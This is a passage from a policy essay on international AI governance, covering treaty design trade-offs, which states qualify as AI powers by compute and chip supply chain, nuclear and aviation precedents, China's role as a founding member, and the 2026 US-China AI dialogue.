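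In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a treaty that sets a separate limit for each member. If any invited state refuses, bargaining goes to another round. In his five-state example, four states would each pollute by 1 unit without a treaty, and the fifth would pollute by 2. He compared a treaty among all five with one that excludes the fifth.

| | State 1, the proposer | States 2, 3 and 4, each | State 5 | Total pollution |
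|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty of four | 0.465 | 0.333 | 2 | 3.465 |
| Treaty of five | 0.514 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.182 |

The reluctant state makes only a modest cut, but states 2, 3 and 4 cut more deeply than they would without it. Its cut makes the treaty more valuable to them, so the proposer can ask more of them before they refuse. The proposer pollutes slightly more in the larger treaty, but the others' extra cuts far outweigh this.

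In the example with A, B, C and D, the same change would have each member accept its own maximum instead of the group's minimum. The effect before leakage would be 40 + 15 + 6.75 + 0, or 61.75, which is more than for any club in the earlier table. D adds nothing, but it no longer limits what the others accept. Leakage would still reduce the total, and some of it would now happen inside the agency, as work moved from A to members with lighter duties.

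Some historical evidence supports Gilligan. GATT let tariffs differ by country, and its early members included some of the world's most protectionist states, including India. European states planning a common currency, by contrast, needed a single monetary policy, and they debated whether to let a hard core of states go ahead first.

Gilligan's model has an important weakness. State 5 would be better off outside a treaty of four than inside a treaty of five. It joins only because the model requires every invited state to agree, so refusing would delay everyone's cuts and leave it none to benefit from. Gilligan acknowledges that real treaties usually start without everybody. His argument answers the worry that reluctant members weaken the rules for the rest, but it doesn't solve Barrett's problem that reluctant states may prefer not to join at all.

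### Evidence from 211 environmental treaties

Bernauer and colleagues tested the trade-off on 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They coded each text for certain features, then estimated how each feature related to the number of ratifications by 2006, controlling for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

| Feature of the treaty | Estimated difference in ratifications |
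|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| A secretariat of its own | −34% |

Precise obligations seem to deter states from joining, as the traditional view predicts, but monitoring and enforcement do not. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators need not always weaken a treaty to gain members, since only some components of depth discourage governments.

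The finding on enforcement would be the most useful one for an AI agency with inspectors, but it is also the least secure. The coding records whether a treaty has an enforcement clause, not how strong the clause is. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that most such clauses in environmental treaties may be little more than nominal, in which case governments had little to fear from them. They would have more to fear from inspectors in a data center. The sample also leaves out failed negotiations, some of which may have failed because someone insisted on real enforcement.

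The figure for assistance to developing countries is so large that it probably reflects more than the assistance itself. Diplomats who offer such help usually want most developing countries to join, and they draft the rest of the treaty with that aim. Even if the true effect were a fraction of 648%, it would be among the largest in the study, and it fits the priority that governments gave to capacity-building before the Geneva meeting. An agency could plausibly attract poorer countries by offering training and equipment, without weakening its safety rules. The study counts every ratification equally, so it does not show whether the same offer would bring in a state with frontier labs.

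### Which kind of problem AI is

Most of this theory comes from work on pollution, where harm grows with total emissions, so every ton avoided helps a little. Some harms from AI work the same way. If AI-assisted fraud rises with the use of poorly safeguarded models, rules that cover three-quarters of the world's compute will prevent a good deal of it, and each new member will help prevent somewhat more. In such cases a partial club is worth having, and the scores in the four-state example are a reasonable guide to its size.

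Other harms could come from a single project. One lab might build a system that its operators cannot control, or release a model that helps a small group make a dangerous pathogen. Strict rules over 90% of compute give little protection if that project is in the other 10%. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. Covering every state capable of hosting such a project therefore matters much more than the average strictness of the rules.

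This changes which of A, B, C and D the club should include. If only A and B can host a dangerous project, their two-state club already includes every state it needs, at a strictness of 60, and admitting C would lower the standard to 45 for no gain. If C is also capable, a club without it leaves C free to host such a project, and 45 is the best common rule available. If D is capable, none of the clubs is adequate, even though D has only a tenth of the compute. The others would have to pay D, penalize it or deny it the necessary chips.

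Gilligan's solution is also less useful against this kind of harm. Members can still differ in what they pay, what they report and what help they receive, but giving one capable state a lighter duty on the dangerous activity itself would defeat the purpose. Favaro and Clark's condition for a pause, that the leading labs stop on the same terms, is the kind of identical rule that produces the trade-off.

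States are less tempted to free-ride when the danger is a weakest-link one, meaning that a single careless state can put everyone at risk. A state that stays out of a pollution treaty still enjoys cleaner air, but a capable state that stays out of an AI agreement and continues the dangerous work endangers itself along with everyone else. The remaining members would also have little reason to keep restraining themselves, so every capable state knows that the agreement depends on its participation. Barrett found that full cooperation is stable when the others would give up if even one state were missing. Five or six capable states might therefore keep an agreement that 190 could not.

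That result assumes that states can detect one another's training runs and that they agree about the danger. A government that doubts the danger will see other states' restraint mainly as a chance to take the lead.

The group of capable states is also likely to grow, as chips spread and open models approach the frontier. A club that includes all of them in its first year may be missing one by its third. States with no frontier labs add little protection against a rogue project today, but a ban on such projects is easier for them to accept now, while they have none to stop, than it will be once they have built the data centers. This is a reason to admit them early, provided that they accept the rule already in force and cannot loosen it by a simple majority.

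## Which states count as AI powers

A club of capable states needs a rule for deciding which states qualify. An AI power is a state whose participation matters because of its AI developers, its computing power or its control over part of the chip supply chain. Some governments would also count a large market or many researchers. Only the United States and China clearly meet all of these criteria.

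The most important test depends on the agency's job. Slowing AI development requires the cooperation of governments with frontier labs. Inspecting data centers requires the consent of the governments that host them, and cutting off chip supplies to a state that refuses the rules requires the cooperation of the countries that make the chips.

### Developers and compute

Developers in the United States released 50 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 30 and those in South Korea five, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations. A model counts toward a country's total if at least one of its authors works at an institution there. A model can be notable without being at the frontier. Dror Poleg used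 the same database in August 2026 to compare the computing power used to train frontier models, and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

Compute is nearly as concentrated, but China's share depends a good deal on the measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips, which could make up roughly a third of all the compute in China. Measured by electricity instead of computing power, China's share is 11.5%, because its chips use more power for the same work, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

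No other country comes close. Europe as a whole has about 5%. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, repeated in The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*, ranked the EU third, followed by Norway and Japan. Norway has a lot of hydropower, but few people would rank it third in AI power among individual countries.

Location and ownership also give power to different governments. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, and some of it is abroad. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates what a country's companies supply from what happens on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link proves government control.

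### Chips, markets and talent

The supply chain test adds countries that the first two tests leave out. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns, and Taiwan makes about 90% of leading-edge AI chips, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. South Korea makes about 6%, and its companies SK Hynix and Samsung are the main producers of the fast memory that AI chips need. American companies design most of the chips. China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026).

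A government with a large market can put pressure on foreign developers by denying them access to it. Europe produces about a quarter of world output, so a company shut out of it would lose substantial sales. Talent is harder to use as a test. China produces far more top AI researchers than the United States, but many of them work in the United States. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head, but that is weak evidence that an agreement would need them to work.

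The table uses a rough threshold for each test: at least five notable models in 2025, at least 5% of world compute, a step in the supply chain that others cannot easily replace, and a market or workforce large enough to influence developers elsewhere. The last two require judgment.

| | Developers | Compute | Chip supply chain | Market or talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
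| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Taiwan | No | No | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | No | No | Yes | No |
| Japan | No | No | Partly | No |
| India | No | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No | Partly |
| France | No | No | No | No |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | No | Not yet | No | No |
| EU as one member | No | Just short | Yes | Yes |

Which states count as AI powers depends heavily on the thresholds. If one notable model were enough, the United Kingdom, France and Canada would also pass in the developer column, raising its total from three states to six.

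### The hard cases

The Netherlands has no frontier lab that it could order to stop, but chipmakers everywhere would struggle to expand without new machines from the Dutch company ASML. Europe 2031 forecasts that a shortage of EUV machines will slow the growth of AI compute. An agency that relied on denying chips to outsiders would therefore need the Dutch from the start. Even so, the Dutch would not fully control the supply of these machines, which depend on American light sources and German mirrors.

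The Gulf states are in the opposite position. The UAE has announced 5 gigawatts of data centers and Saudi Arabia 3.5, which are large amounts compared with the world total of about 30 at the start of 2026. Most of the chips inside would be American designs made in Taiwan, and Washington could refuse to license their export. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) ranks the UAE and the United States as the most competitive places to build, mainly because projects there finish fastest. If war delayed Emirati projects by a year and a half, the UAE would fall to fourth.

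Host countries are also fairly easy to replace. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, compared 85 countries and found that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20%, because hardware is the main expense and costs about the same everywhere. A Gulf government that demanded too much in return for joining might lose the next data center to another country, but inspectors would still need its permission to enter the data centers it already hosts.

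Malaysia fails all four tests, but an agency that tracked chips would struggle to work without it. American and Chinese companies are putting billions of dollars into data centers there (Satariano and Wu 2026, *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*). China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

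South Korea has the best claim to being an AI power after the two leaders. LG's research lab produced four of the country's five notable models, and South Korean memory chips are hard to replace. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign memory, the Chinese company Huawei might produce only about 1% as much AI compute as Nvidia by 2028. Yet in June 2026 South Korea had no publicly known major AI data center in operation.

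Liu and Turobov find that Japan holds positions in many layers of the supply chain but only a few in each, so its cooperation would help enforce export limits without being decisive on its own. India's claim rests mostly on its future capacity. It has a huge population and 5 gigawatts of announced projects, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it would rise from fifth to second in their ranking if it could build a year faster.

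Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, so a British order to stop would apply to only part of the company. France has a domestic developer, Mistral, and plans to build more compute than any other European country. By Europe 2031's figures, France would have somewhat under 8 gigawatts in 2031, about 2% of the world total.

Whether the EU joins as one member or as 27 therefore matters more to France than to the Netherlands. As a single member, the EU would combine Dutch machines and German optics with a market that no developer wants to lose. Most of its members would pass none of the tests on their own. But 27 votes give more influence than one, and EU governments have rarely given up national seats in older organizations. The IAEA's Statute admits only states, so the EU could not join an AI agency that copied its wording. Pax Silica has accepted the EU, Germany, Greece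 and the Netherlands as separate partners, which suggests that a looser body can avoid choosing between the EU and its members.

### How older treaties ranked states

The governments that drafted the IAEA's Statute in 1956 argued over much the same tests. An early American draft gave five seats on the Board to the most important contributors of technical help and nuclear material, and five more to the main producers of material. Burma feared a monopoly, and Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status." Egypt thought any country claiming superiority should have to prove it. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) recounts these exchanges from the agency's archives.

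Belgium, whose uranium came mostly from its colony in the Congo, argued that there would be no agency without the producers of raw material. The Netherlands could make a similar argument today. Belgium won only part of what it wanted. The Statute named Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal as producers, but only two of them at a time would sit on the Board, for a year each, while the states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" could return every year.

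Nobody defined "most advanced," but so far as the early record shows, the Board seldom changed which states it counted. Ten states held seats on the first Board in 1957 because they were considered the most advanced, five in the world and five in their regions. Nine of them also held such seats in 1963, when Argentina had replaced Brazil.

When a new power emerged, members preferred adding a seat to removing someone. The Statute had nine world-leader seats in the version in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette. In 1984 members agreed to add a tenth for China, but the change took effect only in 1990 because two-thirds of the members had to accept it. A broader reform of the Board that members adopted in 1999 is still not in force.

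All members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, vote on which states count as important. Its founding convention requires adequate representation on the governing council for states "of chief importance in air transport," for those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and for every major region. Under ICAO's rules, the assembly elects these three groups separately. In 2025 it chose ten states of chief importance: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States (ICAO, 2025). India won a seat in the second group. South Korea and the UAE, home of the airline Emirates, won seats in the regional group, according to Centre for Aviation's *ICAO Assembly elects new ICAO Council member states* (2025).

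Voters can also punish a state for reasons unrelated to its importance. Russia lost its chief-importance seat on the UN aviation council in 2022 after invading Ukraine. The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025) reports that Russia got 87 of the 93 votes it needed to return that year. Aviation can manage without Russia on the council, but an agreement to slow AI might not survive a vote that removed China or the United States.

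The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had done so. The cutoff had passed when the treaty opened for signature on July 1, 1968, so no government could then qualify by rushing to test a device. India exploded a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, but neither gained the status, which remains a grievance.

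### A list, a date or a moving threshold

A fixed list is the quickest to write because nobody has to measure anything. The test-ban treaty, for example, names 44 states. But a list goes out of date as fast as the technology changes. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work toward superintelligence, drafted a treaty with a council of two members, the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused without restraining anyone else, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The council could add states with "specific leverage over AI development," so the list can grow if the two original members want it to.

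A cutoff date would be harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons. Other governments can detect a nuclear explosion, but training a model leaves no comparable signal. Stanford HAI notes that the most capable models are now the least transparent, with developers withholding their size and training details, so negotiators would be arguing over estimates. The date would also fix a ranking that changes every year, whereas only a handful of countries have built nuclear weapons since 1967.

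A moving threshold can keep up with the growth of AI compute, but its effect depends on whether it is set as an amount or as a share of the world total. Europe 2031 expects the world's AI compute to grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 by 2031. A threshold of 1 gigawatt would be over 3% of the world total now but less than 0.3% in 2031. By then the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and France could all have passed it if they build what they have announced. A threshold of 5% would rise from 1.5 gigawatts to 18.5 over the same period, and no state outside the United States and China has announced anything near that. Europe as a whole, including Norway and the United Kingdom, would just pass it.

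None of these rules deals well with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government with a modest number of chips can use and adapt such a model without appearing in any column of the table. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and they estimate that two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took only four to five times that. They also expect better methods to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly dangerous models over time. The rules identify states that can advance the frontier, but many more states can misuse models that were at the frontier a year ago. An agency concerned mainly with misuse therefore has less reason to limit membership to AI powers.

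The criteria for council seats can also encourage states to race. The IAEA and ICAO could safely reward states for becoming more advanced, since both were meant to spread the technology. An AI agency that gave council seats for compute or frontier models would reward the activity it might later have to slow down. Only a cutoff date in the past removes that incentive completely, but it ignores everything that happens afterward. A supply chain test creates less of a problem, because a government can't build a company like ASML before the next council election, and another supplier of lithography machines would be less dangerous than another frontier lab.

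Negotiators could reduce the conflict by using the threshold to assign duties instead of seats. Any state with a data center above a certain size would have to accept inspectors, and that size could be lowered as training methods improve. Council seats would be filled by election or from a negotiated list, so a state that crossed the threshold would face inspections but gain no extra vote. The United States and China would still expect permanent seats, and the other members would probably have to agree in order to create an agency at all.

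## Must China be a founding member?

China is an AI power by every test, but whether an international agency needs it as a founding member is a separate question. In May 2026 Lehane proposed a body led by the United States that would include China, but in June he spoke of a forum for democracies.

The argument for making China a founding member is that an agency restraining AI development must cover every state near the frontier, including China. States resist rules they did not write, so China must help write the agency's rules.

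This reasoning has a gap, because covering a state is different from admitting it. Other countries might hold back China's developers by denying them chips, even without Beijing's agreement, and the serious proposals for starting without China rely on this. How much coverage the agency needs also depends on its job. It could train regulators or collect evidence about risks without China as a member, but one capable state that carries on can defeat an agreement to stop dangerous training runs.

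### How far China is from the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Scher and colleagues similarly estimated that a Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused alone, citing a comparison of countries' models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Both figures are about a year old and are based on released models, so they don't account for models that companies in either country have not released.

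A lead of six or seven months is valuable to a company but gives a government little time. If American labs stopped and Chinese labs continued, the lead would probably disappear within a year. American companies began to face a mild version of this problem in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Altman also scaled back OpenAI's development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

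China is much further behind in chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that the best chip China could buy under license was still the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. He thought China's own chip industry was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had tightened the restrictions again, extending them to chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power.

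Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier with roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute. Chip controls have so far limited how much China can build and run, but they haven't put its best models years behind. The gap could widen if progress comes to depend more on the quantity of compute. For now, China is close enough to the frontier that an agreement to halt frontier development would have to deal with it somehow.

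The exact gap between American and Chinese models matters less for misuse. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish capable open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. An American lead doesn't stop anyone from downloading these models. Bessent said attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and concluded that American labs must keep their lead. If he is right about the attacks, they are also a reason to want Chinese developers under common safety rules, even if those developers stay a year behind.

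### A treaty built around two states

Scher and colleagues go further than most people who want China included. Their draft treaty, published through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025, would forbid all parties to develop artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task), possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the only initial members of its Executive Council.

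The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. To make this enforceable, it would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips.

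Scher and colleagues expect the two leading states to suspect each other of hiding chips, so the draft protects each government's own efforts to gather information about the other. Neither state would have to trust the other or a neutral inspectorate. A technical body would coordinate the rest of the verification.

The council would be small so that few governments have to agree when the rules need changing, but the coalition would grow to include as many countries as possible. States that joined could own and operate AI chips under supervision, while those that stayed out would lose access to the chips and to the equipment for making them. If an outsider pursued superintelligence anyway, members could move from sanctions to stronger measures to disrupt the project.

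The draft also restricts research, because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 90,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years. Many more countries could carry out the smaller run, so an agreement between the two leaders would become less and less adequate if research continued elsewhere.

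Their estimates of how long a pause would last fit this picture. A pause by the United States alone would last about six months and a joint pause with China a couple of years, so China's participation would add perhaps eighteen months. That is a large gain, but it is short compared with the decades that might be necessary, and it isn't clear how far today's frontier is from superintelligence. On these estimates, adding the rest of the world to a two-state agreement is nearly as important as adding China to an American pause.

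Scher and colleagues think the rest of the world would join as governments came to understand the danger. The coalition could also offer them security and access to AI infrastructure, or impose sanctions on those that refused. They expect India and France to accept rules that those countries would have little part in writing, so the draft is weak evidence that states must write the rules they live under. Scher and colleagues treat China differently because it is too powerful for the others to compel.

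They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to any of this. The United States would also have to give up its technological lead, and inspections might expose sensitive information. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then moving toward the full agreement in stages.

### What happened when rivals did not write the rules

Nuclear diplomacy offers one case of a rival that helped write the rules and one of a rival that stayed outside for decades.

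The Soviet Union was at first cool toward the American proposal for an atomic agency, but it joined the drafting of the IAEA's Statute in 1956 and belonged to the agency from its start in 1957. It was a difficult member, and for several years it sided with India and others who wanted weak inspections. After it changed its position around 1963, the two superpowers generally agreed that the inspectors should keep other countries from getting the bomb. Including the Soviet Union delayed strong inspections, but those inspections would have mattered much less if half the industrialized world had rejected them.

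China joined the IAEA only in 1984, more than 25 years after it opened. Beijing had little choice until 1971, because the government in Taiwan held China's place. After that, its absence was largely its own decision.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a cleaner test because it counted China as a nuclear-weapon state, so China could have joined, kept its arsenal and avoided the inspections that other members had to accept. These favorable terms were not enough to bring in China, which had no part in writing them. Beijing denounced the treaty as discriminatory and stayed out until 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. While it was outside the treaty, according to American officials, China helped Pakistan's weapons program.

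France helped draft the IAEA's Statute and had a seat on the committee that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it left that seat empty and, like China, did not join the treaty until 1992. An invitation to help draft rules therefore does not guarantee that a state will accept them. Nor is it always necessary, since China eventually accepted several sets of rules that others had written, including those of the World Trade Organization. But all these cases took a long time, and an AI agency that had to wait a quarter of a century for China would be useless for slowing development now.

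The IAEA's founders also let the Soviet Union help draft the Statute without giving it a veto, since the Statute could enter into force without Soviet ratification. An AI treaty could treat China the same way, which would give Beijing a reason to negotiate seriously without letting it block the agency from opening.

### What China says it wants

China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, issued in October 2023, supports talks within the United Nations on creating an international institution to govern AI. It holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt supply chains. It also calls for risk-based testing and for keeping AI under human control.

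So China does not reject an agency on principle. But Washington would find China's conditions hard to accept, because the initiative condemns measures like American chip controls. An agency that began as a club of democracies would confirm Beijing's complaint about exclusive groups. The two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose would give China a privilege that it tells developing countries nobody should have, which would both please and embarrass its negotiators.

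Xi has kept to the safety part of this position in his meetings with Trump. At the White House in September 2026, he said that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control." According to China's account of the talks, he also proposed that they jointly prevent its misuse (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). These public statements come from a government that is also trying to catch up, and they show much more about what China is willing to discuss than about what it would let inspectors see.

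Since the 2023 initiative, China has founded WAICO, which probably makes it less willing to join another agency late. If the United States and its allies present it with finished rules, it can call on WAICO's other signatories for support. WAICO is a weaker reason to leave China out of the founding, though some would say that China no longer needs a place in anyone else's agency. WAICO doesn't include the United States, so it can't tell Beijing what American labs are doing or get them to slow down. If China wants assurance about American AI, it needs an agreement that the United States has joined.

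### The case for starting with allies

Some governments would rather start with countries that already work together, partly because inspections would be easier to arrange. To check a training run, an inspector may need to see a company's chips, its code and its customers' work, and an American developer would open its data center to British or Japanese inspectors much more readily than to Chinese ones. The government testing offices in allied countries already have a network and some experience of working on the same models. These countries could agree on an inspection method, try it on their own companies, and have it working by the time China begins negotiating.

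A smaller, friendlier group should also agree sooner and on stricter terms, and the model by Downs and colleagues suggests those terms could last as others join. China and the United States would need to settle their quarrels over export controls, spying and Taiwan before they trusted each other with much, and they would bring those quarrels into any agency that included both.

The United States and its partners control most of the chip supply chain, which might make their rules matter outside the club. If they acted together, they could offer China access to chips in return for accepting inspections and safety rules. China would then bargain as an applicant. If it were a founder, it could insist on ending the chip controls before agreeing to anything else.

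Amodei set out the best-known version of this idea in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), under the name "entente." A coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with a growing group of countries that supported its strategy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American program that led to the IAEA. He hoped that even the coalition's strongest adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. His plan therefore also had room for China, but on terms the democracies had already set.

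The plan had a serious problem as a basis for safety, because the coalition had to race to win. Scher and colleagues reject proposals to race ahead while slowing opponents, and they class this plan among them. Amodei has since shifted his emphasis, arguing in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that denying chips to autocracies for a few years could let democracies develop AI somewhat more slowly and carefully. His slowdown in September put some of that into practice. He still fears a Chinese lead, but he now treats the American lead partly as time to work on safety.

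Others hold a similar mix of views. Altman proposed a forum under American leadership in July, then wrote in September that no amount of competitive pressure justified recklessness. Bessent wants to keep the American lead and also exchange testing methods with China. These views don't amount to a call for China to be a founding member of an agency, but few people who take a slowdown seriously now claim that the allies could sustain one by themselves for long.

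Inspections among allies are easy to arrange but have limited value, because allies have the least reason to worry about one another. The United States, for example, has little fear of secret training runs in Britain. Outsiders may also not believe the results. In the 1960s, members of Euratom, Western Europe's nuclear organization, inspected their own civilian facilities, and the Soviet Union objected that West Germany and its allies would be checking themselves. As a compromise, the IAEA would verify Euratom's findings. An allied AI agency could develop good inspection methods, but it would probably need to let China change them before China relied on them.

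Most of the disagreement about chips is about how long China will depend on foreign ones. If Bessent is right that Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, the allies can build their agency first and negotiate later. But he also said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while the country tried to build its own supply. Every new restriction gives China more reason to build that supply, and China can retaliate by using its control of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Founding the agency with allies alone therefore assumes that it will mature faster than China's chip industry.

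The allies could still do a good deal before they needed China to join. They could agree on what counts as a serious incident, test inspection methods and set binding rules for their own companies, which own most of the world's AI compute. But if the agency's main purpose were to halt frontier development, they would have to bring China in within months of starting the halt.

### The summits of 2026

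Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. These meetings are the best available evidence of what the two governments can agree on.

The May summit led to a Board of Trade, but its results on AI are less clear. In China's account of the September talks, Xi spoke of continuing a dialogue on AI, which suggests that some exchange was already under way.

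In September the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI. It also said both sides had agreed to use that name, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese announcement called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, prints the two statements together, and they are nearly identical apart from the name.

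On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

After the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and in starting any major military operation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a wider agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Bessent's account of what the leaders agreed is safer to rely on because it is more specific and he was on the trip.

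| Subject | What they agreed or announced | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | Exchanges on risks and benefits; testing practices on the agenda | Whether it will lead to any commitments |
| Incident channel, September | A direct way to warn of serious incidents | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel, what follows a warning |
| Military AI, November | Human involvement in major military operations, by Bessent's account | How either side would apply the pledge or check the other |

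EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that two months after the channel was announced, public statements still did not explain who would run it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that the military pledge also came with little explanation.

None of these steps limits what a lab may train. They resemble Cold War hotlines more than arms control, and a hotline can work between governments that agree on very little else. The channel could still matter for a future agency, because the two governments can't use it properly until their officials agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, and an agency would need the same definition. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough in September but valued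 the working groups.

The summits also suggest that the United States may be at least as hard to recruit as China. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting he rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi gives up little by calling for restraint while the United States has the most to restrain, and he might become less keen if China took the lead. But anyone proposing an agency with both countries as founders must now persuade Washington as well as Beijing.

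### A deal between the two first, and an agency later

A third possibility is for the United States and China to make a narrow agreement between themselves first and create the agency later. They already have a dialogue and a channel. They might next agree to report large training runs, then to accept checks on them, and only then bring the arrangement to other states as the core of a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar staged approach.

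Some safety researchers treat a strong international agreement as the best outcome and plan for worse ones. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Plan A assumes that governments want such an agreement enough to end most of the racing and slow development for perhaps ten years. Plan B assumes that the agreement isn't achievable but that the US government makes extra lead time a top national security priority, which leaves one to three years to work on safety. These rough planning figures indicate how valuable Greenblatt thinks an agreement would be, and one that strong is hard to imagine without China.

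A deal between the United States and China would be quick to negotiate by the standards of treaties because it has only two parties. But Downs and colleagues advise beginning with the states keenest to cooperate, and this deal would begin with the most powerful ones instead. If the United States will accept only an incident channel, the agreement would start there, and later members would inherit a weak rule rather than a strict one.

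The two governments would also need other countries' help fairly soon. They could not restrict the world's supply of advanced chips without Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which would want to know what they were enforcing and why they had no say in it. American allies might fear that Washington would trade away their interests to reach a deal with Beijing. For poorer countries, a treaty already settled between the two largest AI powers would be worse in one respect than an allied club, because they would have no rival bloc to turn to for better terms.

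The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent on this point. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed separate drafts in 1965 and took two years to produce identical ones. The two countries left the article on inspections blank because they still disagreed about Euratom. Countries without nuclear weapons then pressed for changes, and in less than a year the text gained a duty to pursue disarmament negotiations and a stronger promise to share civilian nuclear technology. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

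## A founding coalition without the United States and China

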